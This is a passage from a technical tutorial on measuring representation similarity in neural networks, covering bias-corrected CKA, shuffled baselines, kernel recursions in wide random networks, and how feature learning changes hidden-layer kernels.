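Song and colleagues (2012) removed them. If k and h are the uncentred kernels of the two layers, the quantity that the numerator estimates is the expected value of

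k(x₁, x₂)h(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁, x₂)h(x₃, x₄) − 2k(x₁, x₂)h(x₁, x₃)

over four independently drawn inputs. The second and third terms do the work of centring. The corrected estimate averages this expression over all choices of four different inputs from the sample. There is a shortcut that avoids listing them. Set the diagonals of the two uncentred kernels to zero, call the results K̃ and L̃, and compute

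S(A, B) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((P−1)(P−2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(P−2)] / (P(P−3)),

where 1 is a column of ones. The corrected CKA is S(A, B)/√(S(A, A)S(B, B)).

For the square and the rectangle of the previous section, which have four inputs, the correction lowers CKA from 0.78 to 0.59. For two single-neuron layers with the uncorrelated patterns u₁ and u₂, it lowers CKA from 0 to −0.5. The corrected value is negative because two random patterns with mean zero on four inputs have an average squared correlation of 1/3, so zero correlation is less overlap than expected by chance.

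Murphy and colleagues showed how much the correction matters for real recordings. They compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had seen the same 720 images, then repeated the comparison after shuffling the brain responses so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling barely lowered the uncorrected CKA but reduced the corrected CKA to zero. With the true pairing, the corrected CKA was small but positive in the early visual areas. Only the corrected CKA recovered the familiar pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

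The second source of bias is the pairing of each neuron with itself. The denominator of CKA (see the formula in the previous section) contains the squared covariances between all pairs of neurons within each layer, including each neuron's own squared variance. These variance terms belong in the denominator if the recorded neurons are the whole layer, but they get too much weight if the neurons are a sample from a larger population, as in a brain recording. This makes the denominator too large and CKA too small. The numerator is unaffected because it pairs neurons from different layers.

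In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues calculate the loss. After the correction for inputs, the expected CKA is approximately the true CKA divided by

√((1 + (γ_A − 1)/N_A)(1 + (γ_B − 1)/N_B)),

where γ is now the participation ratio of the whole population. If we record 200 neurons from each of two identical populations with a participation ratio of 300, the score is about 0.40 when it should be 1. More inputs do not help. Their remedy is to compute S for every pair of different neurons within a layer, each treated as a layer of its own, and average the results. This average replaces S(A, A) in the denominator.

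They tested the remedy on recordings from two macaques. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal should have a CKA of 1. The older estimates were well below 1 and depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 0.45 in the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late area. An artificial network's late layers matched IT less well than its early layers matched V1, but the match between the two monkeys fell by a similar factor from V1 to IT, so the network's lower score in IT need not mean that it is a worse model of that area.

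One correction lowers the score and the other raises it, so which to apply depends on what is being compared. Xiong and colleagues point out that N/(N + P) can also be too low. If the inputs are held fixed and the neurons of the Gaussian example are treated as random draws from a population, both layers come from the same population, whose kernel is 1 for an input with itself and 0 for two different inputs. The true CKA is then 1, and the sample score of 0.5 is an underestimate. In a comparison of two particular trained networks, all the neurons are observed and only the inputs are a sample. In a test of whether two ways of training lead to the same kernel in very wide layers, the neurons are a sample too.

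### An unbiased estimate of squared distance

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. The ratio of CKA's corrected numerator and denominator is biased, even though each is unbiased on its own. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in general.

Their proof uses two uncorrelated response patterns, φ₁ and φ₂, each with variance 1. Every neuron in population A has the pattern φ₁. In population B, a neuron has φ₁ with probability p and φ₂ otherwise. The true CKA is

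p/√(p² + (1 − p)²).

Suppose we record N neurons from B. Only the number of them with the pattern φ₁ carries information about p. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimator's average can equal it over any range of p. The squared Procrustes distance in this example is 2 − 2√p, which is not a polynomial either.

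The squared centred kernel distance is 2(1 − p)², and twice the share of neuron pairs in B that both have the pattern φ₂ is an unbiased estimate of it. In general, the squared distance is the sum of a term for A with itself and a term for B with itself, minus twice a term for A with B. Xiong's group estimates the first two terms with the correction for inputs and neurons, and the third with the correction for inputs alone. The combined estimate is unbiased because each term's estimate is unbiased, but it can be negative when the two layers are nearly identical.

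The estimate still varies from sample to sample. Let ε = 1/P + 1/N_A + 1/N_B (the paper writes M for the number of inputs P). The bound is

variance ≤ C(CKD² × ε + ε²).

For layers that differ, the standard error shrinks in proportion to √ε. For identical layers the first term vanishes, so the error shrinks faster, in proportion to ε. The constant in the proof is at least 65,536 times a factor that depends on the neurons, and Xiong's group did not try to reduce it. The bound is therefore too loose to serve as an error bar, but it does help in choosing how many inputs and neurons to use. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons per layer, ε is 0.03. Raising the number of inputs to 10,000 lowers ε only to 0.020, whereas using 200 inputs and 200 neurons per layer lowers it to 0.015.

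The dimension of the input space doesn't appear in ε. This is surprising, because learning one neuron's response to every possible image from examples takes a number of images that grows exponentially with that dimension. Estimating the distance takes far fewer, because it is an average over small groups of two neurons from each layer and four inputs. Its variance comes from overlap between groups. Two random groups share an input with probability about 16/P, however complicated the inputs are, and share a neuron in A with probability about 4/N_A.

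C depends on the fourth power of a neuron's deviation from its mean, so it could still vary with dimension. It doesn't if responses have a fixed maximum, as those of biological neurons do. Preactivations have no such maximum, but the proof also covers normally distributed ones if their variances stay bounded.

Xiong and colleagues checked the rate in three settings:

- In random networks with one hidden layer, they varied the input dimension from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The variance relative to the squared distance did not get worse. With many inputs and neurons it even fell, because the true distance shrank as the dimension grew.
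- They trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and sampled neurons from a layer of 1,536. The variance followed 1/P + 1/N both on ImageNet test images and on a different set of 8,233 pictures of objects against white backgrounds.
- In recordings from V1, V4 and IT of two macaques, with 22,248 images and roughly 200 to 500 recording sites per region, all three regions gave the same pattern.

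The variance of CKA followed no such simple rule. When the group ranked all pairs among the four networks and six brain recordings by similarity, rankings from small samples also matched the full-data ranking less accurately with CKA than with the distance. They attribute this to CKA's denominator, which must also be estimated. The distance doesn't require that estimate, but it is therefore sensitive to overall scale.

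### Shuffled baselines and the claim that large models converge

A more general remedy is to measure how high the score would be by chance. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one layer, so that its responses no longer belong to the same inputs as the other layer's, and compute the score again. Shuffling leaves each layer's own geometry intact, including everything that inflates CKA, and destroys only the correspondence. Gröger and colleagues repeat this at least 200 times, take the value τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, and report

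(score − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. In the Gaussian example with N = P and a true CKA of 0.25, the shuffled scores lie near 0.5. The raw score of 0.625 becomes (0.625 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.25, the true value.

The method can also correct for a search over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 12 layers have 144. More pairs mean more chances for a high score, so deeper models tend to look more alike. The baseline must repeat the search by applying one shuffle to all layers of a model, computing all the scores and taking their maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result somewhat.

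Gröger's group applied this to a well-known claim. Huh and colleagues had proposed in 2024, under the name Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the representations of neural networks become more alike as the networks grow, even between models of images and models of text. The test used 1,024 images with their captions and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Some layers had eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. The table gives the correlation between the language model's capability and its best similarity score with a vision model:

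| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA, corrected for inputs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The last score is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. The fraction expected by chance is 10 out of 1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

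Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry was therefore an effect of width and depth. Correcting for inputs alone left a correlation of 0.65, probably in large part because that correction doesn't account for the search over layers. All 204 pairs still scored above chance with both linear CKA and nearest neighbours, and agreement about which inputs are neighbours grew with capability. The group concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same calibration, using one shuffle for all layers and then taking the maximum.

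Shuffling can't restore similarity lost by recording too few neurons, which is why Xiong and colleagues prefer an unbiased estimator where one exists. It also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if the sample contains ten frames from each of a hundred videos, one should shuffle whole videos.

### A procedure

1. Draw the inputs at random from the population that the conclusion is about, and run both networks on the same ones. Estimate the participation ratio γ of each layer and use many times more inputs than that. Check that the corrected score stays put when you double P. If neurons are a sample too, keep the numbers of inputs and neurons roughly equal unless one is much cheaper to collect.

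2. Use the correction for inputs whenever you compute linear CKA. Add the correction for neurons if the recorded neurons stand for a larger population. If overall size matters to the question, report the unbiased squared distance as well.

3. Shuffle the inputs of one network at least 200 times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including any search for the best layer. An untrained network is a separate baseline, because shuffling does not remove resemblance that two networks owe to their inputs and design.

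4. Resample the inputs and the neurons together, with replacement, and recompute the score to see how much it varies. Resampling only the inputs hides the error that comes from the choice of neurons. Use the spread of the resampled scores and not their average, because drawing with replacement produces duplicates, and duplicates bring back the self-pairs that the corrections removed.

5. Do not use this resampling to decide whether the distance between two layers is zero, since it becomes unreliable there. A permutation test can answer that question, but it has to exchange neurons between the two layers at random, not shuffle the inputs.

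## What does the covariance look like before training?

Training usually starts from random weights, but in a wide network H is nearly the same for every random draw. One can calculate it from the inputs, the nonlinearity and the variance of the weights, without building the network.

### Why preactivations are close to Gaussian

Let the weights be independent draws with mean 0 and variance σ_w², and the biases independent draws with mean 0 and variance σ_b². As before, each neuron divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of terms. If the weights come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the first layer's preactivations are exactly Gaussian at every width, because a sum of fixed inputs with Gaussian weights is Gaussian. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) starts from this fact. On P inputs, a first-layer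 neuron's P preactivations are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their covariance matrix determines their joint distribution.

In the second layer, the incoming activations are random too. If we hold them fixed, each preactivation is again a sum of fixed numbers with Gaussian weights. Its covariance between inputs is σ_w²Φ + σ_b², where Φ is the activation kernel of the layer below, and different neurons are independent. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* that this holds exactly at any width. The preactivations depart from a Gaussian only because Φ varies from one draw of the weights to the next. Since Φ is an average over N neurons, this variation shrinks as N grows, and the preactivations approach a Gaussian.

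Weights drawn from other distributions give the same limit by the central limit theorem, because each preactivation is a sum of many small independent terms. Radford Neal noted this for one hidden layer in 1994. Lee's group extended it to deep networks by letting the layers become wide one after another, and *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves it for fully connected networks under general conditions on the weights. The result applies to random weights, but feature learning can make preactivations far from Gaussian.

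### From one layer to the next

The covariance of one layer now fixes that of the next. For inputs x and x′,

H_next(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²,

where u and v are Gaussian with mean zero, variances H(x, x) and H(x′, x′), and covariance H(x, x′). The first layer starts the recursion with σ_w² x·x′/D + σ_b². The new entry for a pair depends on only three old entries, so the other inputs in the sample do not matter.

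For most nonlinearities one computes the average numerically. ReLU has a closed form, which Lee and colleagues take from earlier work by Cho and Saul:

H_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(H(x, x)H(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where cos θ is the correlation H(x, x′)/√(H(x, x)H(x′, x′)). For an input paired with itself, θ = 0 and the formula gives σ_b² + σ_w²H(x, x)/2. Without biases, σ_w² = 2 therefore preserves the variance. At that scale a correlation ρ = cos θ becomes (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π:

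| Further layers | Start at −1 | Start at 0 | Start at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The correlations rise because ReLU activations are never negative. Even when two preactivations are uncorrelated, the product of their activations is positive on average, so the next layer's weighted sums are positively correlated.

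### Why a comparison needs an untrained control

Suppose such a network receives four inputs in two pairs. In the first layer, the correlation is 0.8 within each pair and 0 between pairs. These correlations rise to 0.83 and 0.32 in the second layer, and to 0.87 and 0.60 in the fourth. The linear CKA between the first and second layers is 0.999, and between the first and fourth it is still 0.99. The pairs have moved much closer together, but CKA ignores overall scale, and the inputs are still grouped into the same two pairs.

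Two very wide, untrained networks with independent random weights would even score 1 in every corresponding layer, because the recursion gives both the same H. Both networks only pass on similarities already present in the inputs, which the shuffled baseline doesn't remove.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem in the first layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. They made two randomized networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 images, the two randomized networks had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95. Small-sample bias raises both scores when there are so few images, so which score is higher is more informative than the values themselves.

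They correct for this by subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the input kernel from each layer's kernel and comparing what remains. This reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the randomized networks and 0.72 for the trained ones. In a larger test, they counted how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored above the range of randomized pairs. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 did with the adjusted score, compared with none or 28% with plain CKA, depending on how the weights were randomized. Both scores failed almost completely in the last four blocks. The adjustment can also remove input structure that a trained network kept because the task needs it.

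A simpler control is to compute the same score on untrained copies of the network, with the same design, width and weight scale, and see how much training changes the score. The change can be very small in early layers. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports a CKA of nearly 1 between the first layer of a trained network and the same layer before training.

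### Which weight scales make inputs converge or separate

The correlations of the ReLU network rise with depth, but other networks pull similar inputs apart. The study of such effects goes by the name of signal propagation. Take two almost identical inputs with equal variance. Their activations differ by about φ′(u)(u − v), so each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(u)²].

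If χ is below 1, similar inputs move together. If it is above 1, they separate.

Networks with bounded nonlinearities such as tanh or the sine have two main phases. In the ordered phase, all correlations tend to 1. Lee and colleagues explain that the biases dominate here, and since every input receives the same biases, all inputs end up in nearly the same place. In the chaotic phase, the weights dominate, and the correlation between any two different inputs approaches the same fixed value below 1, however similar the inputs were at the start.

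The sine makes this easy to check, because its recursion has a closed form:

H_next(x, x′) = σ_w² exp(−(H(x, x) + H(x′, x′))/2) sinh H(x, x′) + σ_b².

With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the variance settles at about 0.80, where χ = 1.20. For two inputs with correlation 0.99, the gap between the correlation and 1 therefore grows by a fifth per layer at first. The correlation falls to 0.73 after 20 layers and tends to 0 as depth increases.

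CKA can be misleading in very deep chaotic networks. There, H has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, whatever the inputs were. After centring, all such matrices are multiples of one another, so the uncorrected CKA of two such layers is 1, even though neither layer retains any information about which inputs were similar. The correction for inputs removes the diagonal, which makes CKA zero divided by zero.

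The phases meet at a boundary where χ = 1 and correlations change slowly. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) single out one point on this boundary in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. For tanh and the sine, that point is σ_w = 1 with no biases. There the variance shrinks only as 1/depth, and the correlation between two inputs tends to a limit that depends on their initial similarity. With smaller weights and no biases, the correlation in theory still depends on that similarity, but the variance falls exponentially. In their sine network, the variance dropped below the precision of the computer's arithmetic after a few dozen layers.

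Their analysis does not cover ReLU. Lee's group notes that in ReLU networks all inputs become perfectly correlated in the limit of infinite depth, for every choice of weight and bias variance. When σ_w² = 2 and there are no biases, χ is exactly 1, so the correlation approaches 1 slowly, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/depth².

### How far a finite network strays from the recursion

In a layer of N neurons, H is an average over N random terms, so its entries scatter around the predicted values. For the first layer with Gaussian weights, the variance of an entry is

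(H(x, x)H(x′, x′) + H(x, x′)²)/N,

with the predicted values on the right. Two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 therefore have a typical measured covariance of ±0.03 in a layer of 1,000 neurons.

Each further layer starts from the scattered H of the layer below and adds its own scatter. Combette and colleagues estimate that, at the critical point, the relative error for Gaussian weights grows like √(depth/width), which is 0.31 at depth 50 and width 512, up to constant factors. The error arises mainly because a Gaussian weight matrix stretches some directions more than others. An orthogonal matrix, whose rows are perpendicular and equally long, stretches all directions equally, so the error stays near 1/√width at any depth, or 0.04 at width 512. They derived these rates for the variance of a single input and assumed that they also apply to pairs. Their simulations of sine networks with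 512 neurons per layer agree. With Gaussian weights, the correlations of individual pairs drifted randomly from layer to layer, but the averages over groups of similar pairs stayed close to the recursion. With orthogonal weights, the individual correlations were stable too.

A control for a deep, narrow network therefore requires several untrained copies, each with a different random initialization, to distinguish an effect of training from the variation between initializations.

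### Residual networks

Many modern networks are residual: each block adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Kawase and Ota (2026), in *Collective Kernel EFT for Pre-activation ResNets*, analyse a simplified, fully connected version at initialization. If each block multiplies its contribution by a small number ε, the recursion becomes

H_next = H + ε²(σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²).

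With ε = 0.05, one block adds to H only 1/400 of what a plain layer would replace H with. Neighbouring layers of an untrained residual network are therefore even more alike than those of a plain one.

Kawase and Ota simulated five million random tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer and 800 blocks, and the average H followed the recursion throughout. By the last block, finite width had lowered a diagonal entry by only about 0.007 on average. Individual networks varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.87 according to their theory. The recursion can therefore be almost exact for the average network but inaccurate for a particular narrow one.

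How much depth can change H depends on how the blocks are scaled. According to *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), if a network of L blocks multiplies each block's contribution by 1/√L, each block adds about 1/L to the variance, and their combined effect does not vanish as L grows. If the factor shrinks faster than 1/√L, the combined effect vanishes as L grows and H stays equal to the kernel of the data. All layers of such an untrained network would then have a CKA of 1 with one another and with the raw inputs.

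### What lazy training leaves unchanged

The recursion also describes the hidden layers after lazy training, where small changes spread over many weights are enough to fit the data. The preactivations need to shift by only about 1/√N, which moves the entries of H by at most 1/√N, and by less where the shifts cancel. This is no more than the entries vary between random starts. *Dynamics of finite width Kernel and prediction fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) describes the kernels in the lazy limit as varying between random starts but staying fixed during training.

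Such a network can still learn a great deal through its readout. If we train only the readout, by gradient descent on the squared error, the error splits into components along the eigenvectors of Φ, and each component decays at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For the same two pairs of inputs, with the readout on the third layer, Φ is half the fourth layer's H, which has correlations of 0.87 within pairs and 0.60 between them. The eigenvalue for telling one pair from the other is about five times as large as the one for telling two partners apart, so the network learns labels that distinguish the pairs about five times as fast as labels that distinguish partners within a pair. If the hidden weights also train lazily, their many tiny shifts contribute to the output as well, and a different fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, replaces Φ.

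Lee and colleagues measured how well a fixed kernel can do. They used the recursion to predict with an infinitely wide network whose hidden kernels never change. For a new input x*, the prediction is

kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹t,

where K is the recursion's kernel on the training inputs, k lists the kernel values between x* and those inputs, t holds the labels and σ² is an assumed noise level. The result is a weighted sum of training labels in which similarity sets the weights.

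On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this method classified 55.7% of test images correctly using 45,000 training images, against 53.1% for the best ordinary fully connected ReLU network in the comparison. On handwritten digits the figures were 98.8% and 98.6%. The comparison covers only fully connected networks, and convolutional networks do far better on CIFAR-10. A fully connected network can go from guessing to 98.8% on handwritten digits while the CKA between each hidden layer and the same layer before training stays at 1, so good accuracy in such a network is not evidence that its hidden layers have changed.

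## How does feature learning change the covariance, and which measurement shows it?

Lazy training leaves the hidden kernels almost unchanged from their random initialization. Feature learning adds a component that depends on the labels. In the simplest networks, this component is a multiple of yyᵀ, the matrix of pairwise products of the training labels. With labels of +1 and −1, an entry of yyᵀ is +1 if the two inputs are in the same class and −1 if they are in different classes. Adding it to H therefore moves the members of each class together and the two classes apart.

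### An explicit formula for linear networks

In a linear network the activation equals the preactivation, so H and Φ are the same matrix. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky calculate it for Bayesian training, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. A setting is more probable if it fits the training labels better and if its weights are smaller. One can sample from these probabilities by running gradient descent with added noise and a steady pull of the weights towards zero (weight decay). The formula below is for the limit in which the network fits the labels perfectly, so only the preference for small weights decides between solutions. The readout divides by N, and the width and the number of inputs grow together. The kernel of hidden layer ℓ is then

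H_ℓ = H₀ + s^(L−ℓ) Y U^(−(L−ℓ+1)) Yᵀ.

- L is the number of hidden layers, and ℓ runs from 1 to L.
- H₀ is the input kernel, the inner products of the inputs divided by the number of input dimensions.
- Y holds the training labels, with one row per input and one column per output. With a single output it is the column y.
- s is the variance of the readout weights before the network has seen any data. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky set it to 1/P^(1/L), because the readout weights would otherwise grow with P and undo the division by N.
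- U is the covariance of the readout weights after training, taken over neurons. It satisfies U^(L+1) = s^L YᵀH₀⁻¹Y, and with a single output it is just a number.

In the last hidden layer of a network with a single output, the label term arises because each neuron responds to the labels in proportion to its readout weight a. Its preactivations scatter around (a/U)y. Multiplying them by a and averaging over neurons gives y, because the average of a² is U, so the network outputs the correct labels. The product of a neuron's preactivations on two inputs, averaged over neurons, includes the corresponding entry of yyᵀ/U, which is the label term for ℓ = L.

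Suppose there are two hidden layers and 100 orthogonal inputs, scaled so that H₀ = I, with half labelled +1 and half labelled −1. Then s = 0.1, yᵀy = 100 and U = 1. In the table below, the strength of the label pattern is the eigenvalue of the kernel for the eigenvector y. Label alignment is the cosine between the kernel and yyᵀ, which equals yᵀHy/(‖H‖ yᵀy).

| Layer | Kernel | Strength of the label pattern | Label alignment |
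|---|---|---|---|
| Input | I | 1 | 0.10 |
| First hidden | I + 0.1yyᵀ | 11 | 0.74 |
| Second hidden | I + yyᵀ | 101 | 0.995 |

The uncentred cosine is 0.74 between the input and the first layer, 0.80 between the first and second layers, and 0.20 between the input and the second layer. Centring changes each value by at most 0.002. The corresponding angles are 42.1, 36.5 and 78.6 degrees. The first two add up to the third because all three kernels are mixtures of the same two matrices, I and yyᵀ. The first layer's kernel is exactly halfway in angle between I and yyᵀ because I and 0.1yyᵀ have the same norm.

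The halfway position results from many small changes that all follow the same pattern. The label term changes each of the first layer's 9,900 off-diagonal entries by only 0.1, while the diagonal entries are about 1. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled a network with 200 neurons per layer and 200 inputs in three classes. The class blocks were weak in the first layer's kernel and clear in the second's, even though the kernels were averages over many samples.

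A single network is noisier still. With 100 neurons per layer, random scatter in the entries of the first layer's kernel raises its expected squared norm from 220 to about 343, which lowers its label alignment from 0.74 to about 0.59. The formula holds only for large N and P, so its values at 100 inputs are also approximate.

With more hidden layers, the label pattern builds up in smaller steps. Its strength in layer ℓ is 1 + P^(ℓ/L), so in a network with four hidden layers the label alignments are 0.39, 0.74, 0.96 and 0.995. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, find a similar pattern when the width goes to infinity for a fixed number of inputs. For orthogonal inputs, labels scaled to length 1 and no noise, each layer multiplies the strength of the label pattern by the same factor r, where

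r^(L+1) − r^L = γ₀².

Here γ₀ is the strength of feature learning, and the readout divides by γ₀N. For two hidden layers and γ₀ = 2, the factor is 2, so the strength goes from 1 in the input to 2 in the first hidden layer and 4 in the second.

### Measuring on new inputs

The orthogonal example is limited as a model of learning, because fitting the training labels doesn't help the network predict the label of a new input that is orthogonal to all the training inputs. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's formula for arbitrary inputs has the same form as the one above, with the network's average predictions in place of the labels. The average prediction for such a new input is zero, so its entries in the kernel gain no label term. But on the training inputs, the label alignment of the last layer is 0.995 even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

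High label alignment on the training set therefore shows that the network has fitted its labels, but not that it has learned features that generalize to new inputs. On images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, where the classes have real structure, a linear network with 100 neurons per layer and 100 training images also formed class blocks on 100 test images. Label alignment has to be computed on inputs outside the training set to show that the features are useful.

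### The same term under gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent adds a label term too. Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), follow infinitely wide networks from random weights in steps small enough to treat as continuous. For one hidden linear layer and orthogonal inputs, H starts at I and ends at

H = I + (√(1 + γ₀²‖y‖²) − 1) yyᵀ/‖y‖².

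To see why, take one neuron with readout weight a, and let h be the component of its preactivations along y, that is, the sum of label times preactivation over the inputs, divided by ‖y‖. The training error changes a in proportion to h, and h in proportion to a. If τ is the total push so far, the solution is

a = a₀ cosh τ + h₀ sinh τ, h = h₀ cosh τ + a₀ sinh τ,

where a₀ and h₀ are the starting values. These are uncorrelated across neurons and have variance 1, so the average of ah is sinh 2τ and the average of h² is cosh 2τ. The network's output along y is the average of ah divided by γ₀, and training stops when this reaches ‖y‖, which means sinh 2τ = γ₀‖y‖. The average of h² is the strength of the label pattern in H, and it ends at cosh 2τ = √(1 + γ₀²‖y‖²).

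In deeper linear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the kernels move further from their starting point at the same γ₀.

### Nonlinear networks

With a nonlinearity, the learned component is no longer an exact multiple of yyᵀ. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations for this case split each neuron's preactivation on an input x into two parts. One comes from the initial weights and is Gaussian. The other accumulates during training, and its main term adds up, over time and over the training examples x′,

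γ₀ × (error on x′) × Φ(x, x′) × (gradient signal on x′).

Φ is the activation kernel of the layer below, taken between the current time and the time of the update. The gradient signal measures how much the output would change if the neuron's preactivation on x′ changed. An error on one photograph therefore shifts the preactivations on every photograph that produces similar activations in the layer below. A further term accounts for using the same initial weights to compute both the output and the gradients. As γ₀ goes to zero, the accumulated part vanishes, leaving the Gaussian part.

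The kernels determine how neurons behave, and an average over neurons determines the kernels, so one solves the equations by alternating between the two until they are consistent. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the solution on a network with three hidden tanh layers and ten CIFAR-10 images. It predicted the kernels and the distribution of preactivations at the end of training, with a nearly perfect match at widths of about 500 and above. Ten images are few, but solving the equations requires computing a kernel for every pair of inputs at every pair of times.

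#### How much of a change comes from one layer's weights

*Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2021) isolates each layer's contribution by comparing two kernels. The post-kernel, here Q, is the kernel that a layer's preactivations would have if its incoming weights were random. Q equals the activation kernel of the layer below times the variance of the weights. The pre-kernel is H, the kernel that the preactivations actually have. In a wide untrained network the two are equal, so a difference between them after training is due to what the layer's own weights have learned.

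For the last hidden layer, if it is linear and the readout has unit variance, their equation is, apart from a small term,

H⁻¹ = Q⁻¹ − δδᵀ/N.

Here δ lists the remaining errors on the training inputs, divided by the variance of the noise that the training procedure assumes. Solving for H gives

H = Q + Qδδᵀ Q/(N(1 − χ)), with χ = δᵀQδ/N.

The addition again has rank one and points along Qδ, the remaining errors δ after the post-kernel Q spreads them over similar inputs. If Q is the identity, δ is proportional to y and the addition is a multiple of yyᵀ. The number χ measures the amount of feature learning. At χ = 0.5, for example, the kernel is twice as strong in the direction of δ as it would be with random weights.

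In the layers below, H is a compromise between matching its own post-kernel and reducing the mismatch in the layer above. The labels therefore influence every layer, though they enter the equations directly only at the top.

Seroussi and colleagues estimate that χ grows with the training error times P²/N, where P is the number of inputs and N is the width. At the same training error, doubling the number of inputs has the same effect on χ as quartering the width. A very wide network can therefore still change its kernels if it has enough data. For fully connected networks, however, they had to scale down the readout to get appreciable feature learning at large widths.

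#### Adaptive kernels

Lauditi and colleagues show that the formula for predicting labels from a fixed kernel also works for infinitely wide networks that learn features, but the kernel then depends on the training labels. With squared error and noisy training, this kernel is the last hidden layer's activation kernel after training. For training without noise, it is the tangent kernel (defined below), but only with weight decay, because otherwise the influence of the initial weights never fades. A network of 5,000 neurons trained on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes matched the kernel prediction with weight decay and deviated from it without.

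Adaptive kernels had a lower test error than fixed kernels at telling aeroplanes from cars, except over a narrow range of small training set sizes, where feature learning overfitted.

In this theory, the preactivations z of one neuron on the training inputs have a probability proportional to

exp(−½ zᵀΦ_below⁻¹z − ½ φ(z)ᵀΦ̂φ(z)),

if the weight decay is 1. The matrix Φ̂ carries the influence of the labels down from the layers above, and it vanishes in the lazy limit. What remains is the Gaussian distribution of an untrained network. With ReLU and feature learning, the second term makes the distribution non-Gaussian, as Lauditi and colleagues confirmed in trained networks. Seroussi's group, by contrast, treats preactivations as nearly Gaussian even when the kernels change a lot, and justifies this for kernels with many strong directions. The difference matters for comparisons, because H determines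 Φ only if the preactivations are Gaussian.

Lauditi's group also trained a five-layer ReLU network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a range of γ₀ values and measured how closely each layer's uncentred activation kernel aligned with the labels. Alignment rose with γ₀ in every layer. The last layer aligned first, and earlier layers followed as γ₀ increased, which agrees with the formula for linear networks. The theoretical kernels matched the measured ones, but the calculation started from the trained network's kernels with some noise added. The match therefore shows that the trained kernels are a stable solution of the theory's equations, but not that the equations would lead to them from any starting point.

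### When one rescaling factor is enough

A much simpler theory often predicts a network's errors just as well. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) started with the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide untrained network and multiplied it by a single number, which they calculated from the data, the depth and the width. They compared the theory's predictions with samples from Bayesian neural networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to ten hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images or random inputs. On average, this factor accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference between the networks' errors and the infinite-width prediction.

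Rescaling the untrained kernel worked even for a network in the feature-learning regime, with four hidden ReLU layers and trained on 1,000 images of cars and planes. This is puzzling at first, because the measured kernel of the last hidden layer had strong class blocks. Multiplying a kernel by a number does not change its CKA with any other kernel, so the rescaled kernel still has a CKA of 1 with the untrained one.

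The rescaled kernel describes the network's outputs rather than its layers. When the network fits the data almost exactly, the rescaling factor cancels from the average prediction and affects only how much predictions vary between samples of the weights. Reduced variation accounted for nearly all the benefit of feature learning in this experiment. In linear networks, a rescaled output kernel and a label term in the hidden kernels describe the same trained network. Predicting test errors well with a rescaled kernel is therefore no evidence that H kept its shape.

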